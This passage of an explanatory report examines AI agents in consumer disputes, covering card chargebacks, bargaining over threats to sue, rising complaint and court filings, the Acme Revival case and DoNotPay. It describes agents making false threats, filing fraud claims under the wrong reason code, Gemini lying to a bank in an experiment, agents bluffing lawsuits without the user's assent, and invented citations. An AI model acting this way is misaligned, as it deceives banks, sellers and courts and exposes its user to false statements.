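Small sellers come under pressure through their acquirers instead. Visa flags an acquirer when the ratio across all its merchants reaches 0.5%, and treats 0.7% as excessive. The Checkout.com notice lists the same $8 charge for merchants with a ratio of at least 0.5% whose acquirer is over the higher limit. One dispute in a month would give the grinder shop a ratio of about 8%. TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative* notes that acquirers may pass such fees on to the merchants responsible.

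Acquirers can also set their own limits. SeamlessChex's *Visa Chargeback Rules* reports that most processors cap merchants' chargeback rates at 1% to 1.5%, though SeamlessChex sells payment services and its figure is hard to check. A percentage means little for a shop with 12 sales a month, and a sensible processor would also look at the number of disputes. Still, the owner may not know whether another dispute will cost $20 or end the shop's ability to take cards. An agent that writes "one more dispute and Visa will shut you down" exploits that uncertainty with a false statement.

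A refund issued before the customer goes to the bank keeps an ordinary complaint out of the ratio. This doesn't work if the customer has already reported the payment as fraud, because Visa now counts fraud reports that never became chargebacks, according to Basis Theory's *Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program 2026 Updates*.

### How common first-party misuse is

*First-party misuse*, also called friendly fraud, occurs when a genuine cardholder disputes a valid purchase. It is hard to count because a bank usually can't tell whether the cardholder is lying or has forgotten the purchase. Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell ways to prevent it.

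The most reliable figures cover all disputes, including honest ones. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). It published the figure while announcing six dispute tools that it sells to banks and merchants. The increase is weak evidence of growing dishonesty, because the number of payments Visa handles grew faster over the same period. Chargeflow cites a Datos Insights projection, published by Mastercard, of 286 million chargebacks worldwide in 2026 and 359 million in 2029.

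SeamlessChex's *2026 Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program Guide* attributes to Visa an estimate that misuse accounts for roughly 75% of all disputes. That estimate deserves little weight, since the same guide gets Visa's monitoring limits wrong. Escalent asked merchants and issuers for their own estimates. In 2018, merchants reported much more misuse than issuers did, but by 2025 the two groups largely agreed. Escalent thinks the estimates converged because most firms now track customers' disputes and follow up on suspicious ones. However, its surveys measure what firms believe about their customers, and 20% of issuers still don't track how many transactions each customer disputes.

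Escalent's definition also includes customers who don't recognize a charge, perhaps because the name on the statement differs from the shop's. Some of them would drop the dispute if they understood what the charge was for. In the survey, customers went straight to their bank in 75% of disputes. When they asked the merchant first, the merchant resolved 44% of cases by answering a question and another 31% with a refund or replacement. An agent that can read its user's email might prevent many mistaken disputes by finding the order confirmation. Consumer agents could therefore reduce accidental misuse even if they make deliberate misuse easier.

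### A truthful notice, a bluff and a false claim

The dispute notice in the grinder example is the easiest of these to defend, because the chip is real. For a quality complaint in the United States, such a notice also helps meet the legal requirement to try to settle with the seller first. It gives the owner a chance to refund the money without paying a dispute fee.

A buyer who dropped the grinder could send the same notice. Carrying out the threat would mean lying to a bank to get money, which is ordinarily fraud. But the buyer may never have to carry it out, because on a small sale the seller has reason to pay before anyone examines the facts. Someone who made this threat over ten $40 purchases from different sellers could collect $400, and each seller would have saved money by giving in.

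An agent can also turn a valid complaint into a false claim by filing it under the wrong reason code. Suppose an item really is chipped, but the agent tells the bank that the buyer never authorized the payment. The claim then falls under code 10.4 instead of 13.3, which can be harder for a small seller to answer. The seller could show that the buyer passed an extra identity check at checkout, if the shop used one. The seller could also point to two undisputed purchases, made 120 to 365 days earlier, that match the disputed one on details such as the device, but a first-time buyer has no earlier purchases from the shop. According to Chargeflow, Visa has also accepted purchases from other merchants as evidence since October 24, 2026. This should help small sellers whose acquirers can get the data.

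Visa's procedure for fraud claims also puts more of the burden on the seller's side. The acquirer (the seller's bank) has to take a fraud dispute to arbitration and risk the $600 fee, as Elavon's *Visa transactions Chargeback reason codes* shows, whereas the buyer's bank has to do so in a dispute over faulty goods. Few owners would risk that fee over a $180 grinder, even with good evidence.

Suppose the true claim has a 60% chance of winning the $180 and the false one has a 90% chance. The true claim is then worth $108 on average and the false one $162. An agent trying only to maximize the refund would lie to gain an extra $54 on average. Gemini did lie to a bank in the Vals AI experiment with the expired train refund.

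The false claim can count against the owner twice in Visa's monitoring, because the same payment may produce both a fraud report and a dispute. It can also hurt the buyer, because under the CFPB's rules a bank investigating an unauthorized charge may ask for a signed statement or a copy of any police report. The buyer would then have to sign a false statement or admit that the claim was false, even though the original complaint about the chip was sound.

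### Purchases and disputes by agents

Card networks have published much more about agents that buy things than about agents that dispute payments. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that Visa added express terms for purchases by agents to its rules in April 2026, including requirements for verifying identity, while Mastercard's public processing rules still didn't mention agents. Chargeflow reports that neither network has a reason code for an agent's mistakes. If an agent buys the wrong model of grinder, the buyer might file under Visa's code 13.3. If it spends more than the buyer allowed, the claim may fall under 10.4. In both cases the seller has to answer a dispute over the agent's mistake, and it counts toward the seller's dispute ratio like any other.

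American Express plans to treat AI agents' mistakes separately. In *The next generation of commerce*, it promises to protect US credit card customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error, if the agent sent American Express the customer's confirmed instructions. The customer must first try to return the item where possible. A buyer who set a $200 limit and got a $260 grinder would probably be protected, but one who asked for a "really nice" grinder might not be, because vague instructions may not qualify. Card networks and technology companies are developing records of consent that could help settle these cases.

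A dishonest customer could also blame an agent for a purchase they asked it to make. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns in *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* that a bank may have to refund a customer who says "my agent did it but I didn't ask them to", even if the goods arrived. The firm also expects agents to automate false refund claims by buying an item, complaining, getting a refund and starting again. These are predictions, and the firm gives no figures for how often either happens.

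Clear rules on whether an agent may file a dispute for its user are hard to find. Visa is preparing for software to do much of the work of answering and reviewing disputes. Its new tools include one that uses generative AI to write merchants' replies and predict which disputes they can win, and another that summarizes merchants' documents for bank staff.

US credit card rules make some claims easier for an agent to start than others. The CFPB's rules let anyone report a possible unauthorized use of a card, as long as the bank gets the relevant facts, but a billing-error claim requires a written notice from the consumer. An agent writing on a user's instructions could probably provide that notice, though the rules don't directly address this case. A bank could reasonably ask the buyer to confirm either kind of claim in the bank's app before taking money from the seller.

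## Complaints, demand letters and lawsuits at almost no cost

A buyer who disputes a card payment leaves most of the work to the bank. Suing takes more effort, which used to keep many small claims, valid or not, out of court. An AI agent can now do most of the paperwork for a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator.

### What makes a threat to sue credible

Let *p* be the claimant's chance of winning in court (not, as earlier, the chance of carrying out a threat), *W* the sum at stake and *c* the cost of suing. A claimant who cares only about money will sue if:

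*pW* > *c*

Suppose a claimant has a probability *p* of winning *W* in court and would spend *c* on the lawsuit. The threat to sue is credible only if *pW* is greater than *c*, and a firm that knows it isn't can ignore the threat. If the threat is credible, fighting would cost the firm *pW* on average plus *d*, the cost of its defense. The firm should therefore be willing to settle for up to *pW* + *d*, but not more than *W*, because it could end the matter by paying the claim in full. The claimant should accept anything above *pW* − *c*.

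Suppose two customers each want $500 from a laptop repair shop. One got a laptop back with a cracked screen and has a 60% chance of winning a lawsuit, for an average award of $300, but suing would cost $350 in fees and missed work. The other thinks the laptop has been slower since the repair and has a 10% chance, for an average award of $50, and suing would cost $120. Neither sues, because it would cost more than the average award. If an AI agent brings the cost down to $5, both can credibly threaten to sue.

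| | Cracked screen | Slow laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Average award (*pW*) | $300 | $50 |
| Least the customer should accept, if suing costs $5 | $295 | $45 |
| Most the shop should pay, if defending costs $400 | $500 | $450 |
| Even split | $397.50 | $247.50 |
| Even split if defending costs only $20 | $307.50 | $57.50 |

Lower costs make both good and bad claims easier to bring, but bad claims gain more relative to their merits. The customer with the cracked screen is six times as likely to win as the customer with the slow laptop, but settles for only 1.6 times as much. Most of the slow-laptop settlement reflects the defense costs the shop avoids.

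Defending a claim could become cheaper too. If the shop has an agent that can prepare a defense for $20, both settlements end up close to the average award. So the effect of AI on weak claims depends partly on whether it lowers the cost of defending as quickly as the cost of suing.

### Suits that nobody means to finish

Since the 1980s, economists have studied *nuisance suits*, which people bring to get a settlement rather than a judgment. Rosenberg and Shavell's *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (1985) gives the example of a claimant with a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs $25, and going to trial would cost another $100. The claimant would lose money by going to trial, since the average award is only $10. But the defendant has to spend $200 to answer the claim, or the court will award the full $1,000 by default. The defendant therefore does better to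 settle for $180, even though the claimant would drop the case if the defendant answered it.

In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, even a hopeless claim that fails *pW* > *c* is worth filing if filing costs less than both the defense and the sum at stake. A shop owner who doesn't know how to answer a court form, or is too busy to do it, is in much the same position as the defendant in that model.

Bebchuk argued in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996) that a weak threat can also work when the costs of suing arrive in stages. Suppose the customer with the slow laptop pays the original $120 cost in four stages of $30, and the shop pays its $400 in four stages of $100. At the last stage, the customer would be spending only $30 for an average award of $50, so the shop should believe that the customer will finish. An even split at that point is $85, which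 makes it worthwhile for the customer to spend $30 to get there. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, and at the start the split is $190.

Some weak claims could therefore succeed long before AI, but someone still had to be willing to sue over a slow laptop, and most people weren't. An agent that suggests the lawsuit, drafts it and needs only a tap to approve it could make more people willing, even if the amounts of money involved stay the same.

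### Complaints and lawsuits since 2019

The steepest growth has been at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the companies and expects an answer within 15 days. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), it received:

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
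| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

In 2025, 88% of complaints were about credit reports. People who file these usually want a company to correct or delete an entry rather than pay them. Complaints about other subjects also rose, from roughly 200,000 in 2019 to about 830,000 in 2025.

Companies paid money in under 1% of the 2025 cases, gave some other relief in 37%, and offered only an explanation in 53%. Credit card customers did better, with 12% receiving a payment. Those payments average about $182 across all credit card complaints the CFPB received, paid or not. The companies reported the amounts themselves, but if the amounts are roughly right, a free complaint that takes an agent a minute is well worth filing.

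For two decades, people without a lawyer brought about 11% of civil cases in US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. That was 41,490 cases, nearly double the earlier average, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. The share grew most in areas where the main task is to tell a clear story, such as consumer credit disputes, and hardly at all in patent law.

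Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same share, 16.94%, across all cases filed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But lawyers filed slightly fewer cases than before, so the average number of civil cases per quarter rose by only 2.9%, and the mix of cases changed more than the total.

The new mix still creates more work for the courts. By mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating 2.6 times as many docket entries per court as before AI, counting motions, replies and orders in the first 180 days of each case.

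Neither study covers small-claims courts, where a dispute over a laptop or a grinder would go. A federal case costs $405 to file, and most ordinary disputes between residents of different states must involve more than $75,000 to be heard in federal court. Shah and Levy think the effect is probably larger in state courts, which have simpler rules and lower fees. Their guess is reasonable, but they can't confirm it with their data.

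The Fair Work Commission, an Australian tribunal for workplace disputes, is closer to a forum an ordinary person would use. Dynamic Business reports that it received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023 and 44,075 in 2024–25, and that it projected 50,000 to 55,000 for the following year. Claims that an employer violated a worker's legal rights without dismissing the worker have grown fastest. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent* reports that they are up 135% on the three-year average, compared with 41% for unfair dismissal claims.

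The growth isn't steady from quarter to quarter. The Fair Work Commission's *Quarterly report FWO 1st quarter 2025-26* lists 4,878 unfair dismissal applications for July to September 2025, and its second-quarter report lists 4,841 for October to December.

### How much of this is AI?

All these increases overlap with the spread of AI, but the overlap is weak evidence that AI caused them. CFPB complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers need to measure AI use directly to find out how much it contributes.

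In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used statistical traces of AI writing to estimate its share in 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The estimate reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. For text written before ChatGPT, the method gave a false reading of about 1.5%. The share may have leveled off because fewer people were starting to use AI, or because newer models were harder to detect.

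That estimate puts a rough limit on how much of the increase in complaints AI writing can explain. If 17.7% of all complaints in 2024 involved AI, that would be about 560,000 complaints. Even if people would have filed none of these without AI, something other than AI writing must have caused most of that year's increase of 1.53 million. The limit is loose because people can learn from a chatbot that the CFPB exists and then write the complaint themselves. It also doesn't cover 2025, when the total doubled again.

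In a statement on its complaint system, the CFPB gives several overlapping causes: credit repair firms that use complaints as a business tool, social media influencers who tell followers to complain, and AI tools that "may act as an individual's agent". It doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson put the share at 13.9% among complaints that people without lawyers had written freely instead of on a court form. The average number of cases brought by people without lawyers rose by 55%, from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. If 13.9% of all their complaints were AI-drafted, those complaints would account for less than half of the rise. But the detectors miss people who used AI only for advice.

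Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove that AI is behind the increase, and Shah and Levy themselves call their study descriptive. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, suggests that consumer debt and defaults could be driving people to court, and notes that filings without lawyers also rose by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Hard times probably play a part, but it's hard to explain all of the recent increase that way, because it is much larger than the 2007 to 2013 rise, and that period included a severe recession.

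The best evidence of a link between AI and the growth in claims comes from Australia, where researchers asked the applicants. Shannon and Rothfield's *Drowning in dismissal claims* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the Fair Work Commission indicating that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases use AI to prepare their claims. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, says in the Manjimup-Bridgetown Times' *Fair Work Commission flags major changes* that dismissal claims no longer rise and fall with the job market. Applicants who use AI might have filed without it, but there are enough of them to account for much of the growth.

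### Does the help help?

A complaint written by an agent may be more persuasive than one written by its user. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) studied 1.13 million CFPB complaints from 2015 to March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some relief in 49.3% of the complaints that a detector scored as almost certainly AI-written, compared with 39.9% of those it scored as human-written.

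People who use AI might differ from those who don't, so the researchers also used two features of the complainant's zip code that affect AI use but shouldn't affect a company's decision: how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. With this method, they estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the two features affect relief only through AI use. Neither feature predicted relief before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

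The researchers then ran three experiments with 1,010 people playing complaint handlers. ChatGPT had rewritten real complaints to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants said they were more likely to pay compensation for the rewritten complaints, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. When the two versions were the same length, the difference was 0.17 points. Both effects are small, but the two versions were supposed to describe the same grievance.

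This is good news for people who have a real grievance but write badly. Shin and colleagues also found signs that people who would otherwise have done worse were more likely to use AI, and Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI text in complaints from areas with fewer college graduates. But the data in the study of relief end in early 2024. Companies may since have learned to give less weight to polished writing, and the advantage of writing better than other complainants will shrink as more of them use AI.

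Courts have been less receptive. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged ones cited more law. A company employee can grant a refund because a letter is convincing, but a judge has to apply a legal test, and good writing doesn't satisfy it. AI may also lead people with weaker cases to sue. Even before AI, people who sued without a lawyer in federal court lost 96% of the time, according to a University of Chicago study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

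These results don't show whether easier access is worth having. The customer with the cracked screen had a good claim but couldn't afford to pursue it. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints were more likely to come from people suing for the first time, so they don't just come from a few habitual litigants. Many complaints also get results. The three big US credit bureaus reported giving non-monetary relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before, although they didn't all define relief the same way.

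Hatcher has to deal with the consequences, but he still calls it "a win in terms of access to justice" that a dismissed worker can use AI to learn within minutes that the tribunal exists and that there are 21 days to apply. The same tool can also invent facts to support a weak claim, or make a claim look valid for someone who doesn't qualify, and he objects to both in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

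### How volume weakens the lever

A firm can look into each demand letter if it receives ten a year, but if it receives ten thousand, it needs a policy for answering them. If it can't tell honest customers from bluffers, it has to treat them alike under that policy.

*Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) models a defendant who can't tell which claimants would go to trial if refused and which would give up. When more claimants are bluffing, the defendant offers less to everyone, and more people with sound claims then have to go to trial.

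If a large repair chain can defend a case over a cracked screen for $150, it should be willing to settle for up to $450. If the customer would accept as little as $295, splitting the difference gives a settlement of $372.50. The chain should pay this to everyone who sends a demand letter if all of them would sue. But refusing a bluffer, who wouldn't sue, costs the chain nothing, so once bluffers send more than 17% of the letters, it saves money by refusing everyone. The customer with the cracked screen must then go to court, which takes much more effort than settling and yields an average gain of $295.

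Services such as DoNotPay were automating complaints and legal letters well before agents could send them unasked. An agent that threatens to sue without asking whether its user would do so adds to the number of bluffers. Like Anderson's bluffers, it weakens the credibility that others built by following through on their threats, which mostly harms later customers.

Complaints to regulators can lose their effect in a similar way. In 2025, companies sent about 469,800 complaints back to the CFPB as suspected fraud, another 302,200 as duplicates, and 63,200 because an unauthorized third party was involved. A company doesn't have to answer the substance of a complaint it sends back for one of these reasons. An agent that files the same complaint three times gives the company a reason to ignore the second and third, and perhaps to look harder for grounds to dismiss the first.

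Companies can also fail to answer, and a threat to complain gives little leverage against a company that doesn't expect to answer. In the year to June 2025, about 20% of student loan complaints got no timely reply, reportedly double the previous year's rate, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports record number of complaints on student loans* (2026). Companies judged that only 3.1% of complaints about private student loans and 0.8% of those about federal ones deserved any relief, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Private Education Loan Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026). Nobody has shown that AI caused the late or missing replies, and companies answered more than 99% of all CFPB complaints on time in 2025.

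Agent-written complaints also make complaint data less useful to regulators. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls the complaint system a "critical early warning system" for state attorneys general, who can spot a bad lender from a cluster of complaints. The CFPB now says it can't rely on the data to reflect what consumers are experiencing. If a thousand agents write about one bank in similar words, an investigator has to work out whether the bank has a thousand unhappy customers or whether the complaints come from a widely used template.

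The best-known AI error in court is the invented citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. A customer without a lawyer is even less likely to notice made-up cases. If a demand letter cites them, the lawyer for the company that received it can infer that nobody checked the letter and that the threat may be empty.

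### Acme Revival

Firms also make cheap legal threats against customers. Acme Revival, an electronics repair business in Conifer, Colorado, advertised that it could fix things other shops wouldn't. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser sues to protect consumers* (2025), customers sent in their devices after seeing a reasonable estimate online. Acme then charged an $89 diagnostic fee and quoted a price for the repair, which customers had 15 days to accept or reject. After that, it allegedly blocked them from responding and charged $25 a day for storage, even if they had asked for the device back or told Acme to throw it away.

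At that rate, storing a $125 device for five days costs as much as the device. Acme filed more than 80 lawsuits against customers for unpaid fees, and many of those customers said they hadn't known they owed anything. Some who complained online reported that Acme had sued them for defamation.

Weiser's office says that Acme used lawsuits and threats to sue to get settlements worth far more than the devices. Denver7's *Colorado AG's Office files complaint against Acme Revival on CEO's bankruptcy case* reports that the company collected over $148,000 from 54 people, or roughly $2,700 each, when their diagnostic fees should have totaled about $4,000.

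The settlement formula helps explain why people might pay. Suppose Acme claimed $3,000 with only a 10% chance of winning, but defending the case would cost an out-of-state customer $1,500 in travel, missed work and legal help. That customer should be willing to pay up to $1,800 to settle. A customer who ignored the lawsuit would risk owing the full $3,000 by default. Weiser described the customers' thinking this way: "It's too hard for me to fight it. I will just give in."

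Denver7 first reported on the lawsuits in January 2025. A county judge later dismissed 47 of them because the court had no jurisdiction, and called the storage fees "unconscionable". Acme's owner, Logan Beck, filed for bankruptcy in March. In June, Weiser asked the bankruptcy court not to let Beck escape the debts.

Beck denies the allegations. In a statement to Denver7, he called the attorney general's complaint a "grotesque misuse of state power" and said customers had agreed in writing to clearly disclosed terms. He also said the company had completed thousands of repairs and that some customers were using it to dump electronic waste.

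Acme could do all of this without a sophisticated AI agent because it had standard terms, a template for the lawsuits, and customers for whom defending themselves cost more than giving in. A firm with an agent could do the same to many more people. But its customers could have agents too, and an agent that noticed the jurisdiction problem and drafted a one-page reply would have been valuable to the 54 people who settled. This kind of inexpensive defense would protect both repair shops facing the slow-laptop claim and customers facing claims from a repair shop.

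### Filing fees and making the loser pay

The obvious remedy for claims that cost too little is to raise their cost. Suppose the court charges a $100 filing fee. The customer with the cracked screen still expects to gain $195 by going to judgment, but the customer with the slow laptop expects to lose $55. If the shop has to repay the fee when it loses, as in many courts, the customer with the good claim expects to gain $255.

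A filing fee deters only people who expect the other side to fight. If the shop usually settles for $247.50, a weak claim is still worth filing for $100. Once the customer has paid the fee, going on costs no more than it would have without one, so the threat to continue is as credible as before. The fee is also due up front, and an honest customer who has lost $500 may not have another $100, although courts often waive fees for people with low incomes. Even the $405 federal fee hasn't prevented the rise in cases filed without lawyers.

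Making the loser pay both sides' costs is more effective in theory. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, it eliminates nuisance suits, because a defendant who fights a hopeless claim recovers the cost of the defense. If total costs are $405, the customer with the slow laptop has a 90% chance of paying them and should not sue, while the customer with the cracked screen still should.

But that customer also has a 40% chance of losing a case over a broken laptop and owing $405. The model assumes that people care only about average outcomes, and plenty of honest people would give up rather than take that risk. It also assumes that the shop can collect from a losing claimant, who may have no money.

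One compromise is to make losers pay the other side's costs only when their case was clearly weak. Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, show that when outcomes are uncertain, neither the usual American rule, under which each side pays its own costs, nor the loser-pays rule leads people to bring the right suits. They analyze rules that also depend on how decisively a side wins. Such a rule could spare a plaintiff who lost despite a 60% chance of winning, but a judge would have to spend time deciding how weak a $500 claim was.

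Rule 11 already lets federal judges punish people, with or without a lawyer, for filing papers without a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The rule suits invented citations well, because a court can check whether a case exists without deciding who is right in the dispute. It is less fair to a user who had no idea that the agent made up a case. Requiring agents to check every citation before filing would protect both courts and users, and software should be able to do this.

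### Identity checks

The CFPB has chosen to verify people who file complaints instead of charging them. Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) lists changes announced on June 24, 2026, including two-factor authentication for online accounts, new wording that tells third parties to disclose their role, and a plan to validate addresses. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile number. The CFPB also tells them to dispute errors with the credit bureaus before complaining to it.

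*New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, a statement from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), accuses the CFPB of creating barriers at the credit bureaus' request. It says the CFPB offered no evidence of widespread abuse and no way to tell abuse from a legitimate complaint. It also points out that the warnings and legal statements added in February appear before complaints about any product, including mortgages and debt collection. The NCLC argues in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) that some people with real grievances may abandon their complaints.

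The CFPB's own numbers give some support to both sides. Companies returned nearly half a million complaints as suspected fraud, which could indicate large-scale abuse. But one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of them, and the CFPB acknowledges that companies used the categories differently, so the total may mainly reflect how that bureau classifies complaints.

Industry groups want stricter limits. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus' trade association has asked the CFPB to restrict the number of complaints per phone number. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* describes other proposals to restrict repeated use of the same internet address. Either limit would catch a credit repair firm that files in bulk from one office, but the limits could also catch people who share a library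 computer or a family phone.

These checks may be a poor way to screen out consumer agents. An agent that can read its user's email and text messages could probably pass a two-factor test in seconds, while a person without a mobile phone couldn't pass it. Requiring disclosure is more promising, because if a complaint is marked as an agent's work and a real customer has confirmed the facts, the company has less excuse to send it back as the work of an unauthorized third party.

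### Sorting complaints by machine

An organization that can't reduce the number of complaints can try to process them faster. The Fair Work Commission called the growth in its workload "unsustainable" on current funding and has streamlined how it handles some dismissal claims, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup*. It has also published guidance on using AI, which Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* links to concern about the volume of claims.

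Software could also decide which complaints a person reads first. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of automated decisions on bank complaints, prompts a model to rate how severe a described loss is and how clearly the customer alleges an error by the bank, without judging whether the complaint is justified. Such ratings are quick to produce and could help urgent cases by getting them read on the first day instead of the thirtieth. But a consumer's agent can easily learn to describe a severe loss and a clear error. Complaints that customers wrote themselves, plainly and without exaggerating, would then be read last.

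Shin and colleagues suggest two remedies. Regulators could audit companies to check that complaints with similar facts get similar results, however well people write them. They could also build writing help into the complaint form, so that nobody needs a paid agent to be understood. A form that asked for the date, the amount, the evidence and the company's last reply would serve the same purpose more cheaply. An agent would have less room for eloquence, and the person with the cracked screen could make their case by filling in the form.

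## What earlier consumer bots and dispute services achieved

Companies were automating complaints well before language models could write them. Some filled in templates, some collected claims in bulk for a share of the payout, and some had staff argue with cable companies over the phone. Their results are the closest thing to a track record for consumer agents, though most of the published success rates come from the companies themselves.

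### DoNotPay and parking tickets

Joshua Browder launched DoNotPay in Britain in 2015, at age 18, as a free chatbot for contesting parking tickets. He used a freedom-of-information request to find the top 12 reasons tickets can be disputed, according to infolaw's *DoNotPay*. The bot asked drivers a few questions and generated an appeal if they fit the criteria, according to The Register's *Chatbot lawyer shreds $2.5m in parking tickets* (2016). In Britain it could also file the appeal. When it reached New York in spring 2016, drivers had to file their own, according to Eha's *You Can Now Appeal Parking Tickets Via Bot in New York City* (2016).

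The bot helped the driver state a valid reason for canceling the ticket, if they had one. This process didn't involve a threat.

Browder's own figures for the bot's success grew quickly:

| Date | Appeals | Tickets overturned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 86,000 | 30,000 | 35% |
| April 2016 | 101,000 | about 44,000 | 44% |
| June 2016 | 250,000 | 160,000 | 64% |

Moran (2017) reported in *DoNotPay chatbot now offers more than just parking appeals advice* that Browder's estimate was 375,000 tickets by July 2017. The jump in the spring of 2016 is hard to believe, because the bot would have had to win about 116,000 of 149,000 new cases (78%) in three months to get from the April figures to the June ones.

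In 2017 the lawyer and data scientist David Colarusso asked Browder where the numbers came from. Techdirt first published Colarusso's article in 2023, in *Here’s The Article We Didn’t Run Back In 2017 About DoNotPay*. The 86,000 "appeals" were documents that users had completed with the bot, and Browder estimated that 10% to 20% of them were never submitted. He had polled users about whether they won and applied the resulting win rate to all 86,000.

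Colarusso also looked up five London councils whose reports were easy to find, and found that challenges to their tickets had risen by just under 3%. A rise that small is what we would expect if most DoNotPay users would have contested their tickets anyway, but five councils are too few to prove it, and Browder wouldn't share the data that could have settled the question.

Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, later checked New York's records. Legit's *One paralegal's investigation into DoNotPay* reports that the city reversed only 18,889 tickets on appeal from 2014 through 2016, and treats this as proof that the claim of 160,000 was bogus. But Quartz's *An AI-powered chatbot has overturned 160,000 parking tickets* put only 9,000 of DoNotPay's cases in New York. At a 64% success rate, these would have been 5,760 wins in a few months, nearly a third of the city's three-year total, and Tewson found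 no such spike. The New York figure therefore looks doubtful, but this is only weak evidence about the British figures.

Drivers who appealed without a bot also did well. *London Tribunals are open for justice* (Moran, 2016) reports that London's independent adjudicators allowed 13,572 of 27,696 parking appeals in 2015–16, or 49%, and that councils hadn't contested 5,803 of those. These were formal appeals, a later stage than most of the bot's challenges, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a success rate of 44% would mostly require people to appeal, rather than clever software.

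### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay kept adding services, and in 2017 Browder announced that it would cover 1,000 areas of law. It began selling subscriptions in 2019. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it charged $36 every two months during the period at issue, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised that users could sue anyone at the press of a button.

According to the complaint, when an assault victim chose "Sue Now", the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident. If the user then typed a question or concern, it gave the same irrelevant reply about updating their profile. It then produced a half-page demand letter containing the phrase, a sum of money, and a warning that failure to settle could lead to a costly judgment. The letter was a template version of the court message in the grinder dispute, and its warning was the same whether the user had a strong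 case or no case at all.

The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay's employees had never tested the quality of most of its legal documents, and that the company had hired no lawyers to test them. DoNotPay had promised the California bar in January 2022 that it would stop calling itself the first robot lawyer, but it continued to do so.

Tewson tried the service in January 2023, using an invented contract dispute worth about $17,000. As she recounts in Techdirt's *The World’s First Robot Lawyer Isn’t A Lawyer*, the letter offered a payment plan and set an interest rate, though the chatbot had asked about neither. The service also didn't check whether the claim was too old or too large for small-claims court, or whether the court had jurisdiction over a defendant in Canada. Tewson thought any lawyer who received the letter would know at once that the sender had no legal help. If so, the threat users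 paid for made them look less likely to sue.

The FTC's final order came in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to:

- pay $193,000;
- email a notice about the settlement to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023;
- stop advertising that its service works like a human lawyer, including when it writes demand letters or starts small-claims cases, unless it has competent and reliable evidence;
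- stop misrepresenting what its subscriptions include, whether they save legal fees, and whether its software can find legal violations on a website.

DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order lasts at least 20 years.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about what the company told its subscribers. The FTC didn't accuse it of harming the people who received its letters, and the order doesn't require it to check a claim before sending a demand. A landlord or shop owner who paid because of a baseless letter got nothing. *AI Consumer Protection and the Robot Lawyer* (Weinstein, 2025) favors this kind of case-by-case enforcement, backed by voluntary standards, over a comprehensive AI law. This approach has the advantage of using existing law, but it can be slow. The FTC announced its complaint five years after DoNotPay began selling subscriptions, and an agent can send many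 letters in that time.

DoNotPay helped some people. The company said it had resolved over 2 million cases and saved customers roughly $100 million, or about $50 a case, according to ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*. These are the company's own figures, and it once counted unsent documents as appeals.

### Flight compensation

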